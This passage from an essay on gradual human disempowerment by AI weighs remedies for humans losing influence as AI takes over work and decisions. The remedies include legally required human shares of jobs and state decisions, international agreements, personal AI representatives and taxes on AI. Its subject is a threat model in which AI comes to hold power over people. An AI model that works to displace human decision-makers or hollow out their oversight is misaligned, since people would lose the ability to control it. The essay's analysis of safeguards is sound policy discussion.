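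Sahoo reports that milder measures, such as a formal register for challenging AI decisions, delay the point of no return without preventing it. His text says they move it from 15–20 years to 25–35 years, while one of his charts puts the later date at about 25 years. The published equation has no term for rebuilding capacity, so any continued delegation eventually exhausts it. He therefore assumes the decline that the model is meant to demonstrate. Real agencies can hire and train people, though they may not do so if AI does the work well.

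*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that when junior jobs disappear, people could gain experience through AI-generated practice, much as pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators. If this works, people could keep their skills by spending time in training, without an industry having to reserve a share of its output for them. But this training wouldn't give them any authority, and few would spend years learning a profession that had no jobs for them.

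Requiring a human share would also create an organised group, like the railway firemen's union, with a reason to defend the requirement. But the firemen were defending their own jobs, and teachers protected by a similar law might care little about who runs the courts. People in token jobs would have an interest in keeping the rule unchanged.

An international agreement would deal with the problem of countries that refuse limits. *The AI Layoff Trap* finds that private agreements among firms to automate less would break down, because there are too many firms to monitor, a firm that waits loses customers to its rivals, and later punishment can't undo an investment in automation. Only a few countries lead in AI, so they might find it easier to agree. The history of cultural quotas is less encouraging, because American pressure helped halve Korea's film quota and has delayed Canada's rules for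 streaming services. An agreement on human shares would need the support of the countries that earn the most from selling AI.

### Would disempowerment go unopposed?

Jedlička doubts that people would wait passively for this to happen. In his August 2026 critique, he points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. He concedes that the Luddites had little lasting effect. But AI threatens many highly skilled workers, who may be better at organising. He expects people whose income depends on AI companies to form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", opposed by people who have lost work or autonomy. Redistribution and "protected roles" could keep that conflict from escalating.

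He also objects to the forecast that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". The European Union, China and the United States have different institutions, and he expects AI to spread through them at different speeds and with different results. This makes a single worldwide disempowerment less likely. But the same differences would let countries without limits pull ahead of those with them, so the competitive problem remains.

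The games experiment suggests that opposition could come late. Before seeing the AI's ideas, amateurs predicted that their own games would sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals predicted 17 cents more. People who expect to beat AI have little reason to campaign for protection from it. But both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's plan for a game, so public opinion could change quickly once people saw what AI could do.

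Jedlička does not predict that the opposition would win. A failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. If his argument is right, governments are more likely to adopt human shares, because frightened workers would demand them, among other things. Adoption would not by itself mean that the rules preserved any human influence.

### Other remedies

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt favours other measures in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*. He would give everyone an AI representative that advises them and pursues their interests. He would also make AI companies let outsiders retrain their models, so that customers could choose among versions that served them better. He is sceptical of efforts to make teams of people and AI more competitive, partly because they might speed up AI progress and so barely extend the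 period in which human work is valuable. That objection doesn't apply to a legal minimum human share, which could extend the period without making AI any better.

Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, replies that personal representatives would help only slightly, because states and corporations also pursue goals. Those institutions could presumably afford far more computing power than most citizens. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay asks what a representative could do for a labourer who has been replaced by robots and has nothing to bargain with. A required human share would at least give the representative something to bargain with, so human shares and representatives might work better together.

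Taxing AI and paying the money to people avoids having to define human work, but firms can evade taxes too. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country that relies on a foreign company's AI. The company charges its local business a licence fee and records the profit abroad, so an ordinary corporate tax collects almost nothing in the long run. A tax on robots is easy to collect but misses most of the profit, which comes from software. A levy on digital revenue raises much more, but people would still depend on the government to distribute the money, which is the burden shift Kulveit and his co-authors describe.

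### Creative work, jobs and decisions

Creative work looks like the area where human shares would do least to slow disempowerment. Nobody can reliably check who wrote a song, and a platform required to carry human-made songs doesn't depend on them if its listeners prefer others. Even with perfect compliance, AI would still recommend works and talk with people about them. There may be better reasons to protect this work. In the games experiment, 81 per cent of the designers were at least moderately proud of what they had made, and nearly nine in ten had at least moderately enjoyed making it. A quota could preserve some of that pride and enjoyment, along with musicians' income, without giving people much more control over how culture develops.

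Reserving a share of jobs for humans could give people more leverage, because a strike by drivers or nurses would stop services that everyone uses. But that leverage depends on the government keeping the rule, which costs more as machines improve. Human shares could plausibly slow the loss of income and skill for some years, especially in work that employers can't move abroad. I don't expect them to last for decades if AI keeps getting much better at the same jobs.

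The case for requiring human shares is strongest for decisions, particularly those of the state. Making decisions takes few people compared with running an industry, so the direct cost is small. *The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze and colleagues, 2026) also argues that in some activities, human participation is part of what people are trying to produce. For example, a machine that perfectly predicted everyone's vote in an election would not have given anyone a say. Better AI doesn't weaken that reason for involving people, although it makes delegation more tempting.

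Someone who thinks well-aligned AI would govern better will still see a drawback in keeping people in charge. The more immediate problem is that people with reserved powers may come to approve whatever their AI advisers recommend. Requiring a certain number of people in a decisive coalition would slow disempowerment only if those people sometimes disagreed with their advisers and could act on that disagreement.
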